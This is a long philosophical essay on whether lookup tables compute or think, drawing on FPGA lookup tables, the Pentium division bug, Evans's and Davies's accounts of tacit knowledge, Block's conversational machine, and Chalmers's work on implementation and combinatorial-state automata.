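A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure after it leaves the factory. Its basic parts are lookup tables. Sadrozinski and Wu's *Understanding FPGA Resources* describes one as a memory of 16 one-bit cells with four inputs.

Three of these small tables, one for each bit of the answer, can hold the whole addition table. Together they have 48 cells, as before, and none sends its output to another.

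An engineer can also build the adder from small lookup tables. SparkFun's *How Does an FPGA Work?* shows how a table of four entries can act as an AND gate by holding 0 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, and 1 for 11. Each of the adder's seven gates can be a table of this size, for a total of 28 cells. The carry is then an entry read from one table and used as part of the address for two others.

Setting this carry by hand has the same effect as before. The stored cells are less isolated than in the addition table, though. If we change the carry table's entry for a0 = 0 and b0 = 1, four answers out of 16 go wrong, each by 2. Examining the small tables one at a time would not reveal whether they belonged to an adder. According to AMD's *Look-Up Table* (2025), even the time a signal takes to pass through one is the same whatever function it holds. (Commercial chips often handle carries with special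 circuits. Microchip's *Logic Element*, for example, describes a carry chain that runs from one element to the next.)

Each small table in this adder only looks things up. The whole adder, viewed as a box with four inputs and three outputs, is indistinguishable from the addition table. The carry appears only at an intermediate level of description, on the wires between the small tables.

A defender of the proposal doesn't have to choose that grain in advance. She can ask whether the device has intermediate results of its own at some grain. The answer doesn't depend on which description someone prefers, so this meets part of the granularity objection. But she then has to show that a true lookup table has no such results at any grain, so it matters a great deal whether people may redefine variables freely. The FPGA also shows that even if the parts of a brain or a computer work by lookup, the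 whole may do more than look things up.

### The Pentium's missing entries

A fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994, shows what can happen when a table supplies intermediate results to a longer calculation. The chip divided numbers by a version of long division in base four. At each step, it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. It then calculated a new remainder:

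next remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits allow a later step to compensate when the chip chooses the larger of two acceptable digits. But Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that later steps cannot compensate for a wrong digit in the same way. The remainder has to stay within 8/3 times the divisor's size, and if a wrong digit takes it outside that range, the procedure never recovers.

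Some entries that should have held 2 held 0. Pratt's *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995) works through an example on the edge of the faulty region, with a divisor of 18/16 and a remainder of 3. The chip should have subtracted twice the divisor, leaving 3/4, and multiplied by four to get 3 again. With an entry of 0, it subtracted nothing, multiplied by four and got 12, which was too large for the register and came out as −4. Moler's *A Tale of Two Numbers* describes the best-known case, in which the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33373906 instead of 1.33382044.

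Intel said that an error in a script had left a few entries out of the table, usually counted as five. Shirriff examined the chip and concluded that 16 were missing. No division ever reached eleven of them, so only the other five could cause wrong answers. He also doubts Intel's explanation, because the missing entries follow the line that a misplaced mathematical boundary would produce, a mistake Pratt had already suspected.

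If a table had a separate entry for every pair of numbers, five bad entries would give wrong answers for five divisions. By Pratt's count, the Pentium's five bad entries gave wrong answers for 1,738 pairs at single precision and about 2.3 × 10^21 pairs at double precision, which keeps more digits. That was still only about one division in nine billion, because the bad entries were very hard to reach. Edelman proved that the chip could reach a bad entry only from the entry just below it in the table. The number of wrong answers a fault causes also depends on how often the device uses the faulty part, so it is a poor measure of how much computing the device does.

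The remainder is a better guide. Like the pointer in a conversational table, it helps select the next entry. But each node in a look-up tree already contains the number of the next node, whereas the Pentium calculates each new remainder by subtraction and multiplication. The remainder holds only what the chip still has to divide, so many different dividends can lead to the same one. By the proposal's standard, both the remainder and the digit are intermediate results, even though the digit comes from a table.

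The IBM 1620 also used a table inside a repeated procedure, looking up stored digit sums one column at a time. It had a real carry, because its flag was the same whichever digits had brought a column to ten or more. This procedure let it add five-digit numbers. A single table for all pairs of five-digit numbers would need ten billion entries and would have no carry.

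## Two speakers of a hundred-sentence language

Philosophers of language have asked whether, when two speakers understand exactly the same sentences, one could be working out the meanings while the other only remembers them. The question is similar to the one about adders, but tracing what goes on in someone who understands a sentence is much harder than finding an adder's carry by tracing its wires. Gareth Evans discussed a simple case in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), which Bermúdez (2006) reprinted in *Philosophy of Psychology*.

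Evans imagined a language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. Fa means that John is bald, Ga that John is happy, and Fb that Harry is bald. One hypothetical speaker, Sara, learned the sentences one at a time, as a tourist might learn a phrase book, without using the fact that the same words recur in different sentences. Another, Wendy, knows what each word means and how to combine a name with a predicate. Sara and Wendy agree on what every sentence means.

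Evans compared two theories that could describe such speakers. Each consists of axioms, or basic statements, from which one can derive when each sentence is true. The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". The word theory has 21 axioms. Ten specify whom the names denote, and ten specify which things the predicates apply to. Under the last, a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name denotes. All 100 axioms of the list theory follow from these 21.

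So what Sara and Wendy say about whole sentences fits both theories. As Johnson and Lepore (2004) explain in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, the philosopher W. V. Quine had already distinguished rules that merely fit a speaker's behaviour from rules that guide it, and asked what could show that one set guides her if another gives the same results. Evans chose a finite language to make the problem harder. Speakers of English can't store infinitely many meanings separately, so they must do something else, but anyone could memorise 100.

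### One state behind ten responses

Evans answered that the two speakers differ in the causes of their responses. He called a speaker's relation to such a theory "tacit knowledge" because she need not be able to state the axioms, and he explained it through dispositions. Sara has 100 dispositions, one for each sentence, while Wendy has one for each word. Roughly, Wendy's disposition for the name a is that whenever she hears it coupled with a predicate and tacitly knows what that predicate applies to, she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John.

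This definition alone does not distinguish the speakers, because Sara also responds correctly to every sentence that contains a. Evans therefore added that a disposition requires a single underlying state that helps to cause all the responses. Wendy has 20 such states. Two of them help to cause each response, and each state helps to cause the responses to ten sentences.

Evans thought that a causal explanation of how the speaker's brain produces her understanding would settle which theory was right. But he also allowed evidence from learning. Suppose someone knows the 25 sentences made from the names a to e and the predicates F to J. She then hears Ff and Gf in circumstances that make their meanings clear. If she is like Wendy, she will also understand Hf, If and Jf, which makes 30 sentences in all. If she is like Sara, we have no reason to expect her to understand more than 27. Evans conceded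 that understanding the three unheard sentences would not refute the list theory outright, but the theory could not explain why she understood those three and not, say, Li or Mj.

The way a speaker loses sentences could also be evidence. If forgetting or brain damage removed every sentence containing the word *a* at once, a single state for that word would explain the loss. Evans added that psychologists could test whether a listener hears *Fa* as containing the word *a*.

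This suggests how finely to divide a system when describing it. When many cases share a feature, we look for one state that helps cause the response in all of them, and count that state as one part. A single state for Wendy's whole brain would be too coarse, because it would hide the separate states for her words. A list of her neurons could be too fine, because the state for one word might involve thousands of them.

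But the rule needs a way to count states. Otherwise, someone could combine Sara's ten separate states for the sentences containing a and call the result her "state for a". We can exclude this by requiring the whole state to take part in each response, since Sara uses only one of the ten when she hears Fa.

### Wright's doubts and Davies's refinement

In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) pointed out a weakness in Evans's proposal, which is that it is unclear when two brain states count as the same or distinct. He also denied that neurophysiology would settle the question, since the evidence about learning and loss would itself determine which account of the brain we accepted. If Wright is right, examining a brain more closely will not show how finely to divide its states unless we already know which patterns of behaviour those states have to explain.

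Wright raised three further objections. First, Evans defines knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names, which looks circular. Second, Evans has only 20 states for 21 axioms. The dispositions for the words already cover how to combine them, so no disposition is left for the last axiom to describe, even though the theory needs that axiom to derive the meaning of any sentence. Third, Wright asked why anyone should prefer the word theory. We could keep the list theory and add the non-semantic hypothesis that some single brain state helps to cause the speaker's responses to every sentence containing "a".

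Martin Davies developed Evans's proposal in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a 5% Difference Matter?* (1987). On his account, as Heal restates it in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994), a person tacitly knows a theory if she has a separate internal element for each of its statements, and the causal dependencies among these elements match the logical dependencies among the statements. Davies considered revision as well as loss. If a speaker changes her mind about what one sentence means, her beliefs about other sentences that depend on the same statement should change correspondingly.

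The 5% in Davies's title is the difference between 21 axioms and 20. A theory can omit the general rule for combining words if the axiom for each predicate contains its own copy, as in "a sentence coupling F with a name is true if and only if whatever the name denotes is bald". According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), Davies held that patterns of revision could distinguish this theory from the one with 21 axioms. Suppose people begin to use each sentence to deny what it used to assert, so that Fa means that John is not bald. A speaker with one general rule can adjust by changing one state, but a speaker with a copy in each predicate has to change ten. So there could be a state for the twenty-first axiom, although Evans did not count it.

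Wright preferred to start from information processing. He suggested that to understand how pigeons find their way home, we should first devise a program that would turn what a pigeon can sense into instructions about where to fly, and then find out how the bird embodies it. The program's axioms need not correspond one-to-one with states of the bird's brain. But Wright said that the notion of embodying information urgently needed clarification, and without that his proposal cannot determine how finely the brain's structure must match the program's. Alexander Miller argues in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) that Wright's proposal presupposes the account it was meant to replace, that of Evans and Davies.

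### A table with a wire for every word

Wright's hypothesis about a shared cause is easy to build into a machine. For example, a memory could have 100 cells in ten rows and ten columns, with a row line for each name and a column line for each predicate. The cell where two lines cross holds the meaning of a whole sentence. When Fa arrives, decoders activate the row line for a and the column line for F, and the memory outputs "John is bald".

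The memory stores every meaning separately, just as Sara does. Yet each response uses two of its 20 lines, and each line takes part in ten responses, which are the same numbers Evans gave for a speaker like Wendy. Knowing a word is a lasting condition, and so is a row line's being intact and connected to its cells, although the line is active only briefly. That lasting condition helps to explain all ten responses. So if we fix the grain by looking for common causes, we find a common cause for every word in a device that only looks things up. Similarly, each wire from a predecoder in the addition table helped to select four different sums.

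Davies himself had imagined a similar case, in which a speaker stores a list of 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten memory that depends on two kinds of nutrient. When a supply fails, the speaker loses sentences in the same pattern as someone who has forgotten a word. Johnson and Lepore cite the example to show that the kind of evidence Evans wanted could mislead. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Davies thought the problem was that the causal structure was not sensitive to the information stored. A nutrient keeps a cell alive whatever the cell contains, and a row line likewise selects its ten cells regardless of their contents.

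### Cutting a line, changing a name and adding a predicate

If an engineer cuts the row line for a, the memory loses ten sentences. Wendy would lose the same ten if brain damage destroyed her state for a. But a fault in a single cell removes only one sentence from the memory, and no failure among Wendy's 20 states could do that. Damage can therefore reveal the difference only if someone sees a cell fail, and a psychologist who saw only cut lines would conclude that the memory understood words.

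Activating the wrong line doesn't distinguish the memory from Wendy either. If the engineer activates the row line for b when Fa arrives, the memory outputs "Harry is bald". Wendy would give the same answer if her state for b acted in place of her state for a.

Now suppose that a becomes the name of Mary, whom nobody could mention in the language before. Wendy has to change one state to make all ten sentences containing a about Mary, whereas the engineer has to rewrite ten cells in the memory. If the engineer rewrites only the cell for Fa, then Fa means that Mary is bald while Ga still means that John is happy. No combination of active lines can produce "Mary is bald" until someone writes it into a cell, just as no change of wires could make the addition table output 7.

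Learning a new predicate gives a similar result. Suppose people add the predicate P, for "is tall". Wendy needs one new state, and after hearing Pa and Pb she can understand the other eight sentences that contain P. The engineer can add a column line for P in advance, but it will connect to ten blank cells, and Pa and Pb supply the contents of only two.

| Change | Ten-by-ten memory | Wendy |
|---|---|---|
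| Destroy the row line or state for a | Loses 10 sentences | Loses 10 sentences |
| Destroy one cell | Loses 1 sentence | No equivalent |
| Make a the name of Mary | 10 cells to rewrite | 1 state to change |
| Add a predicate | 10 cells to fill | 1 state to add |

Revision is the most useful of these tests. Someone who can no longer form new memories may be unable to learn another word but still understand the old ones as Wendy does. If an engineer could alter one of that person's word states by hand, the meanings of ten sentences would still change together.

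The common-cause proposal should therefore be amended to count a shared state only if it determines what the responses have in common, so that changing its content changes all of them accordingly. A row line doesn't meet this condition, because it only helps to determine which cell the memory reads, and the fact that the ten sentences are about John is stored separately in ten cells. The amended proposal does count Wendy's thought of John when she hears the name a, which the test for intermediate results would exclude. As long as no other name denotes John, her thought always reveals which name she heard, so by the earlier definition it would merely restate the input, even though she uses it to work out the meaning of the sentence.

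### Ways to fake a revision

The new meaning in this test must be one that the table does not already hold. If a becomes another name for Harry, the engineer can reconnect it to the row for b, and all ten responses change at once. The memory has a single state that determines which row a leads to, but none that determines whom the row is about.

The revision must also concern the word rather than the person. Evans's diagrams include a store of knowledge about John. In someone like Sara, this store has a separate link to each of the ten sentences, while in someone like Wendy it has a single link to the name. If John grows a beard, one change to the store can affect what either speaker thinks on hearing any of the ten sentences. This shows that each speaker has one body of information about John, but not how either understands his name.

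A harder problem is that someone could add machinery to make the revisions look right. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there should not be a revision test's equivalent of the story about nutrients, and it isn't difficult to design one. Suppose the memory has a circuit that rewrites all ten cells in the row when an engineer enters that a now denotes Mary. Anyone watching from outside would see the correlated change that Davies asked for.

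But the circuit can produce "Mary is bald" and "Mary is happy" only by keeping the part of each entry that came from the predicate and replacing the part that came from the name. So the machine combines the meanings of words when a name changes, not when a sentence arrives. Between updates, overwriting one cell by hand still changes only one answer. A defender of the amended proposal can say that the machine replies by lookup and learns by a more structured process. Whether the whole machine is a lookup table then depends on whether we count the updating circuit as part of it, and choosing a finer or coarser grain does not settle that.

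### Why shared states might matter to thought

The amended proposal would be ad hoc if its only purpose were to exclude tables, but Evans's account of belief gives an independent reason for it. A rat that has been ill after eating some food will avoid that food, and its state affects its behaviour in no other way. A man who believes the food is poisonous may keep it from his family, give it to an enemy or take a little every day to build up immunity. What he does depends on his other beliefs and on what he wants.

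Evans concludes that beliefs must have structure. He holds that the ability to see what follows from the belief that a is F and the ability to see what follows from the belief that b is F depend partly on the same capacity. He would not credit someone with the thought that John is in pain unless she could also consider whether other people she knew of were in pain. If he is right, having beliefs requires having states that contribute to many different thoughts, and this requirement does not depend on the lookup table example.

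But Evans did not think that Wendy's tacit knowledge of her language was a belief. She uses it only to speak and understand the language, and she cannot combine it with her beliefs to draw new conclusions. So a state can pass the test without being a thought.

An example from Heal shows how easy the test is to pass. She imagines someone who predicts how other people's hearts will behave by experimenting on a spare heart. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a group of predictions, and changing one of them would alter that group together but leave other predictions the same. On Davies's account, Heal argues, the owner would have tacit knowledge of a theory of hearts just by having a heart to consult. Heal was discussing how people predict one another's thoughts, but her example also applies here, since nobody supposes that a spare heart thinks. The example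 does not refute the causal-interaction criterion, which states only a necessary condition, but it shows that the criterion leaves much about thought unexplained.

### Changing Aunt Bertha's mind

Block's conversational machine at first seems to fail the revision test as clearly as the ten-by-ten memory does. Suppose its programmers wrote replies for an Aunt Bertha who grew up in London, and an engineer wants the machine to answer as if she had grown up in Leeds. No single state holds the fact that she grew up in London, so the engineer has to find and rewrite every entry where the difference matters, on every branch of the tree.

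The judge can nevertheless cause a correlated change just by talking. If he tells the machine that Aunt Bertha's house has burned down, its later replies about her furniture, her insurance and where she will sleep will all reflect the fire, because the programmers wrote them for that history. In the design with a pointer, the news changes one state, which then governs all the later replies. The pointer therefore seems to be a common cause of what many responses share, as the amended proposal requires.

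A defender can reply that Wendy's state for a combines with ten different predicates, whereas the pointer does not combine the news about the fire with anything. If the judge also says that Aunt Bertha has won the lottery, the machine goes to a node for that history. The programmers had to write separate replies for a fire, for a lottery win and for both.

This argument works less well for a history buffer, which stores the remark about the fire in its own place, so an engineer can change it without changing the one about the lottery. But like the memory's row and column lines, the stored remarks together only select a reply that someone has already written.

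Applying the amended proposal to the pointer requires knowing whether some part of it stands for the fire while other parts stand for other things. The pointer's bits are separate physical parts, but the programmers can number the nodes in any order, so there need not be a bit, or a small group of bits, that changes when the house burns down and stays the same when Aunt Bertha wins the lottery.

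## A clock, a dial and machines whose states have parts

To decide whether a pointer has separate parts for the fire and the lottery win, we need to know when a physical device really has the states that an abstract description gives it. Philosophers call this relation *implementation*. Roughly, on the account in David Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), we sort a system's physical states into groups and match each group with one state of an abstract machine. The system implements the machine if its physical states cause one another in the way the machine's rule requires. When we choose the groups, we choose a grain, and with enough freedom to choose, we can find almost any machine in almost any object.

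### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite-state machine that takes no input. Chalmers reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

Putnam argues that a rock can implement a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so he holds that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore group the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and the rest as B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine would. The same method works for any machine without inputs. If having a mind only required implementing the right machine of this kind, the rock would have a mind.

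Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. He does not rely on the claim that these groups are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule them out. To implement the machine, a system must be such that if it were in an A state, it would go into a B state, however it had reached the A state. A slight change in the rock's surroundings at 12:03 might have sent it into a state that belongs to neither group. The machine's rule may also include transitions that this run never uses, such as one from C to D. Putnam's grouping assigns no physical states to C or D, so nothing about the rock makes it true that C would lead to D.

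Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin that unused transitions don't matter to consciousness. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a system rules out some transitions the system could have made, but it is hard to believe that this changes its experience. Chalmers says the argument needs a full reply of its own. His demand that a system be capable of transitions it never makes is plausible at least for thought. He remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it could not have gone any other way and would not be a cognitive system.

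### Adding a clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that even this stronger demand is easy to meet. The object needs a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it.

Consider a machine with four transitions: A to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. We can match its states with the positions of the clock and dial like this:

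| Dial position | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the object only alternates between A and B. But if someone had set it to 2 at the start, the object would have gone from C to D and then to A. From any cell of the table, the next tick takes the object to a state the rule allows, so all four transitions hold, including the two that never occur on the actual run. A larger machine may need more dial positions, and the clock must never stop, or the clock's last state would have no successor.

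So anything with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state machine without inputs, and Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock could serve as the dial. He concludes that these machines are the wrong kind to describe a mind. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so the machine's structure is just a line that ends in a loop, or a few such lines. But a person's next state depends on what happens to her, even if she is blind, deaf and paralysed, because stimulating her visual cortex would still change her state.

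### Adding a record of the inputs

If a machine takes inputs, its rule must give a next state for every pair of state and input. A clock and a dial cannot satisfy such a rule, because they behave the same way whatever the input. For these machines, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements them. If he was right, functionalism would amount to the view that behaviour determines everything about the mind.

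Chalmers imagines two machines that behave identically. One prints 0 whatever number it receives. The other runs a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, printing 0 at every step and at the end, whatever the result. He shows that the first machine implements the second if we attach a dial and a recorder that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, though hardly anyone would say that the first machine tests for primes.

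The proof again depends on grouping. For each sequence of inputs, we work out which state the prime tester would have reached and put the recorder's state into the group for that state. Each sequence leaves the recorder in a different state, so no recorder state belongs to two groups. The dial covers any states that the prime tester cannot reach from its starting state. Every transition then holds for every input. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it unless we add a further condition.

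A complete lookup tree doesn't need a separate recorder, because its pointer already goes to a different node for each history. Chalmers says that a giant lookup table may therefore implement every finite-state machine that behaves as it does. He hesitates because a real tree is finite, so its last nodes have no further transitions, but he asks whether a human with a finite lifetime is any better off. It troubled him that even an infinite table might be as conscious as a person. The result is just as much of a problem for a causal criterion of thought, because if we describe a thinker as a finite-state machine, a lookup tree with the same behaviour has all the thinker's states, and they cause one another in the same order.

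### Fifteen nodes and two states

A machine in Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, is small enough to check this by hand. It reads a series of 1s and 0s and prints whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It has two states, S1 for even and S2 for odd. As printed, Block's table has the two answers to a 0 the wrong way round, so that after two 1s and a 0 the machine would print "Odd". This is the corrected version:

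| State | Input 1 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Prints "Odd", goes to S2 | Prints "Even", stays in S1 |
| S2 | Prints "Even", goes to S1 | Prints "Odd", stays in S2 |

A look-up tree for three inputs has 15 nodes: one starting node, then two, then four, then eight. Eight of these nodes have histories with an even number of 1s, and we match them with S1. We match the other seven with S2. Seven nodes have two successors each, so there are 14 transitions. Every transition on a 1 leads to a node in the other group, and every transition on a 0 leads to a node in the same group. For example, the node for the history 1, 0 is in the S2 group, and another 1 leads to the node for 1, 0, 1, which is in the S1 group. So the tree implements the machine for up to three inputs.

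*Four Challenges to Functionalism* objects that earlier nodes do not generate later ones, and that is true of these 15 nodes. But being at an S2 node and receiving a 1 does cause the tree to be at an S1 node. As whole states, S1 and S2 are causally connected in the tree just as they are in a machine built with a single switch.

Merging nodes gives the same result. If the tree were infinite, all the nodes within a group would have the same future behaviour, so programmers could safely merge them. This would leave two nodes, S1 and S2.

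Chalmers turns this into a general argument. Suppose a thinker's mental properties depend only on the simplest finite-state machine she implements that can produce her behaviour, and any extra structure is irrelevant. All finite-state machines with the same behaviour reduce to the same simplest machine, so any two thinkers who behaved alike would be mentally alike, whatever went on inside them. To avoid this conclusion, one must either deny that the extra structure is irrelevant or stop describing minds as finite-state machines. Chalmers takes the second option and looks for a better kind of machine.

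### Giving the states parts

He thinks the trouble is that the states of a finite-state machine have no internal structure, whereas a brain has billions of parts that affect one another. He therefore defines a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose overall state is a list of components, x1 to xn. Each component can take a limited number of values and has its own rule:

next value of xk = Fk(x1, x2, ..., xn, input)

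A component's rule often depends on only a few of the other components. A physical system implements the automaton if we can divide the system into n parts and match the physical states of each part with the values of one component, so that the transitions hold reliably for every combination of values and inputs. Chalmers also requires each component to occupy a distinct physical region.

These conditions are very hard to meet. An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 overall states, and a physical system that implements it has to go into the right next state from each one. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do this at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

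The requirement of distinct regions is essential because, without it, we could define each value of each component by a list of states of the whole system. Anything that implemented the unstructured machine would then implement the structured one too.

A single pointer fails for this reason. Suppose the thinker we are comparing with the tree has one component that registers whether Aunt Bertha's house has burned down and another that registers whether she has won the lottery. In the tree, we can list the nodes whose histories mention the fire and the nodes whose histories mention the win, but both lists are positions of the same pointer. No region of the machine holds information about one event without the other. Dividing the pointer into bits does not help, because the programmers can number the nodes in any order. A history buffer does have separate regions, but they hold the first remark,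 the second remark and so on. Any of them could contain the mention of the fire, so none is the component that registers the fire.

Giving each component its own recorder would not rescue the old trick, as Chalmers explains. Each recorder would add the latest input to its own record regardless of what the others held, but in the automaton, a component's next value usually depends on the other components. To reproduce that dependence, the recorders would have to copy one another's entire contents at every step. With three components, the records would triple in length each time, so the system would soon be larger than the known universe. After 100 steps, the records would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length.

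Chalmers wants to exclude even this impossible system, because he thinks it lacks the right causal structure. He suggests that a "uniform causal mechanism" should underlie each transition, but leaves the details to others.

He also worries that requiring distinct regions may be too strict. An ordinary computer with virtual memory moves data around, so the region that holds a component can change over time. He suggests treating the computer as an implementation of a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers to where everything is, and then relating this automaton mathematically to the original. The computer would then qualify. But the layout of a look-up tree also determines which node corresponds to which combination of news, so the mathematical relation would need limits to exclude the tree.

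### A register that looks up its next contents

A different kind of lookup device satisfies the definition without any tricks. It has a 20-bit register and takes an eight-bit input. At each tick of a clock, the 28 bits form an address in a memory, and the 20 bits stored there become the register's new contents. The memory needs 2^28 (about 268 million) rows of 20 bits each, or about 671 megabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary computer.

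The device could use this memory to test whether a number up to 255 is prime. Eight bits of the register hold the number, four hold a trial divisor, and eight hold what is left after subtracting the divisor repeatedly. The test doesn't need divisors of 0 and 1, so those values can mark "waiting" and "finished". Given 97, the register counts down from 97 in twos until 1 is left, then starts again in threes, and so on. No divisor from 2 to 9 leaves 0, and 10 times 10 is more than 97, so 97 is prime.

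Each of these subtractions is a lookup, but each bit of the register is a separate physical part, and its next value depends on the other bits as the rule requires. An engineer can check this by flipping a bit by hand. After ten subtractions of 6 from 97, the register holds 37. If she flips the last bit, it holds 36, the countdown in sixes reaches 0, and the device wrongly reports that 97 is not prime.

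We could also answer the question with a *table of replies*, which stores the final answer for each number. It would need 256 rows of one bit, or 32 bytes. The register's memory is a *table of transitions*, which stores what comes next after each state and input. Only the table of transitions goes through a calculation, although it is about 21 million times larger than the table of replies.

A defender of the causal-interaction criterion may not want this device to meet it. The memory stores every transition separately, and it fails the revision test badly. Suppose that one bit's next value depends on only three of the 28 bits. Eight short statements would then describe that bit's behaviour, but to change one of them the engineer would have to rewrite the bit in 33,554,432 rows. The uniform-mechanism requirement that Chalmers suggested might also exclude the device. This is unclear because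 the same decoder carries out every transition, but the contents of each row are independent of all the others.

The defender should nevertheless accept that the device passes. The criterion concerns how later states depend on earlier ones, and in the register that dependence is the same as if logic gates computed each bit. A rule against looking up single steps would also exclude the adding circuit built from small tables. An engineer could shrink the memory gradually. If each bit depends on only three others, 20 memories of eight cells each can replace the 5.4 billion cells, and the register will go through the same states.

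If a defender of the criterion accepts that the device meets it, her claim that lookup tables lack causal interaction holds only for tables of replies. A table of transitions for a whole person would also meet the criterion, although each extra bit in its register would double the number of rows. She need not say that such a table would think, but she can no longer use the criterion to explain why it would not.

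In return, she gets a better answer to the granularity objection. The same register and memory, with the same decoder and wires as in the prime tester, could hold a look-up tree of 65,793 nodes covering every history of up to two inputs. So the hardware cited in the objection cannot distinguish the two machines. They differ because some of the register's bits hold the divisor in the prime tester and others hold the remainder, whereas no group of bits has a separate function in an arbitrarily numbered tree.

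Brown (2012) points out in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* that combinatorial-state automata can perform any computation in a single step, because nothing limits how complicated a component's rule may be. An automaton with one component for the number and another for the verdict could go from number to verdict in one step, satisfying the definition without any intermediate results. A defender who thinks that trains of thought matter must therefore require the right sequence of steps as well as states with parts.

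### Coins in a bucket

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that regrouping is a problem even for machines with inputs. In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller explains the argument with a drinks machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a Coke for 15 cents. The machine has three states, for holding nothing, 5 cents or 10 cents. A physical machine is never in exactly the same condition twice, so the possible sequences of three coins produce a tree of 15 different physical states. Even for a genuine drinks machine, we have to sort these into groups of six, four and five to recover the three states.

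The machine's insides could be replaced with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped into the bucket would leave the water in a new state and make its own pattern of ripples. A designer with enormous knowledge of the water could build a detector that releases a Coke after some patterns, a Coke and change after others, and nothing after the rest. The bucket would then behave like the drinks machine, and we could sort its states in the same way. The detector belongs to the outer layer that connects the system to its surroundings. Godfrey-Smith held that changing this layer could make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent agent.

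The bucket is a look-up tree, though it doesn't look like one. The water holds a record of the coins, and the detector contains a list of what to do for each record. The designer worked out every response beforehand, as Block's programmers did.

Schiller proposes to limit the grouping by counting two physical states as the same computational state only if we could swap them without rebuilding the detector or changing the system's pattern of transitions and outputs. The bucket fails this test because swapping two of its states would produce ripples that the detector was not built to recognise.

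But the odd-or-even tree passes the swapping test. If we swap the node for 0, 0 with the node for 1, 1, the tree prints the same answers. Swapping nodes at different depths changes only how soon the tree runs out. The machine that prints 0 and keeps a record of its inputs also passes, since its output never varies. The test lets us group states that have the same future behaviour, and programmers can merge nodes under the same condition. It therefore excludes strange groups of ripples but does not separate a look-up tree from a thinker who behaves the same way.

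According to Schiller, Godfrey-Smith had an almost identical argument against combinatorial-state automata, which groups the states of each part separately. A natural defence is to require every physical state in a component's group to work properly with every state of the other components. This may be too strict for a brain, whose parts age. A person's neuron as it was at age 20 might not work properly among their other neurons as they are at 70, even if the brain had implemented the same automaton throughout. Schiller faces a similar problem with swapping, and suggests that a brain that has changed enough may count as a new physical computer, which is hard to accept if the person's thinking has hardly changed.

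### Which automaton matters for thought

Every physical system implements many automata at once, including a trivial one with a single state. Chalmers accepts this, but holds that whether a system implements a given automaton is still an objective question, even though people choose which automaton to ask about. This removes one source of the granularity objection. A defender can ask whether the table implements any automaton of the kind that thought requires, instead of whether its states interact at some favoured grain.

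She then has to specify the kind. Chalmers says the relevant level is one fine enough to determine how the system's behaviour comes about, which for a brain is probably the level of neurons or something higher. But a look-up tree also has such a level, made up of its pointer and stored entries. His main claim also gives a sufficient condition for having a mind. A system with the same causal organisation as a brain would share the brain's mental properties, apart from any that depend on the environment. A look-up tree does not have that organisation, so the claim implies nothing about whether it thinks.

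Making the neuron-level automaton of one particular brain a necessary condition would exclude far too much. It would rule out Block's Martians and might rule out other people, since Chalmers allows that causal organisation may vary significantly between individuals. The right automata must be coarser than that, but still detailed enough to capture more than behaviour.

Beliefs and desires are natural candidates for the components. Block gives a reason, unrelated to lookup tables, for wanting structure at this level. There may be no limit to the number of things a person could believe, so a theory cannot simply list beliefs as unrelated states. Beliefs are also systematically related to one another, for example the belief that John loves Mary and the belief that Mary loves John.

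However, beliefs may not have regions of their own. Chalmers notes that in artificial neural networks, a pattern of activity across many units can carry content, while a single unit may have none. If brains work like this, two beliefs can share the same neurons. A brain's neurons would then meet the requirement for distinct regions, but its beliefs would not.

If the defender required only that an engineer be able to change one belief without changing the others, a complete look-up tree would meet this requirement, because it has a node for every combination of news. To remove the belief about the fire and keep the one about the lottery win, the engineer only has to set the pointer to the right node. If the numbering is arbitrary, the bits she must flip differ from node to node, so she cannot make the same physical change to the pointer every time. Requiring one change that works in every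 case would therefore exclude the tree and still allow beliefs to overlap. But it would also exclude some genuine networks, such as the small one described by Geiger and colleagues, in which the same intermediate result takes different physical forms on different occasions.

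## A thinking program rewritten step by step as a table

Defenders of the causal-interaction criterion need to identify a kind of state that a thinker has and a look-up tree lacks. McDermott argues that any such difference is a matter of detail. He says ordinary programming techniques could turn an intelligent program into a look-up tree, and that no step in the process would plausibly destroy its intelligence.

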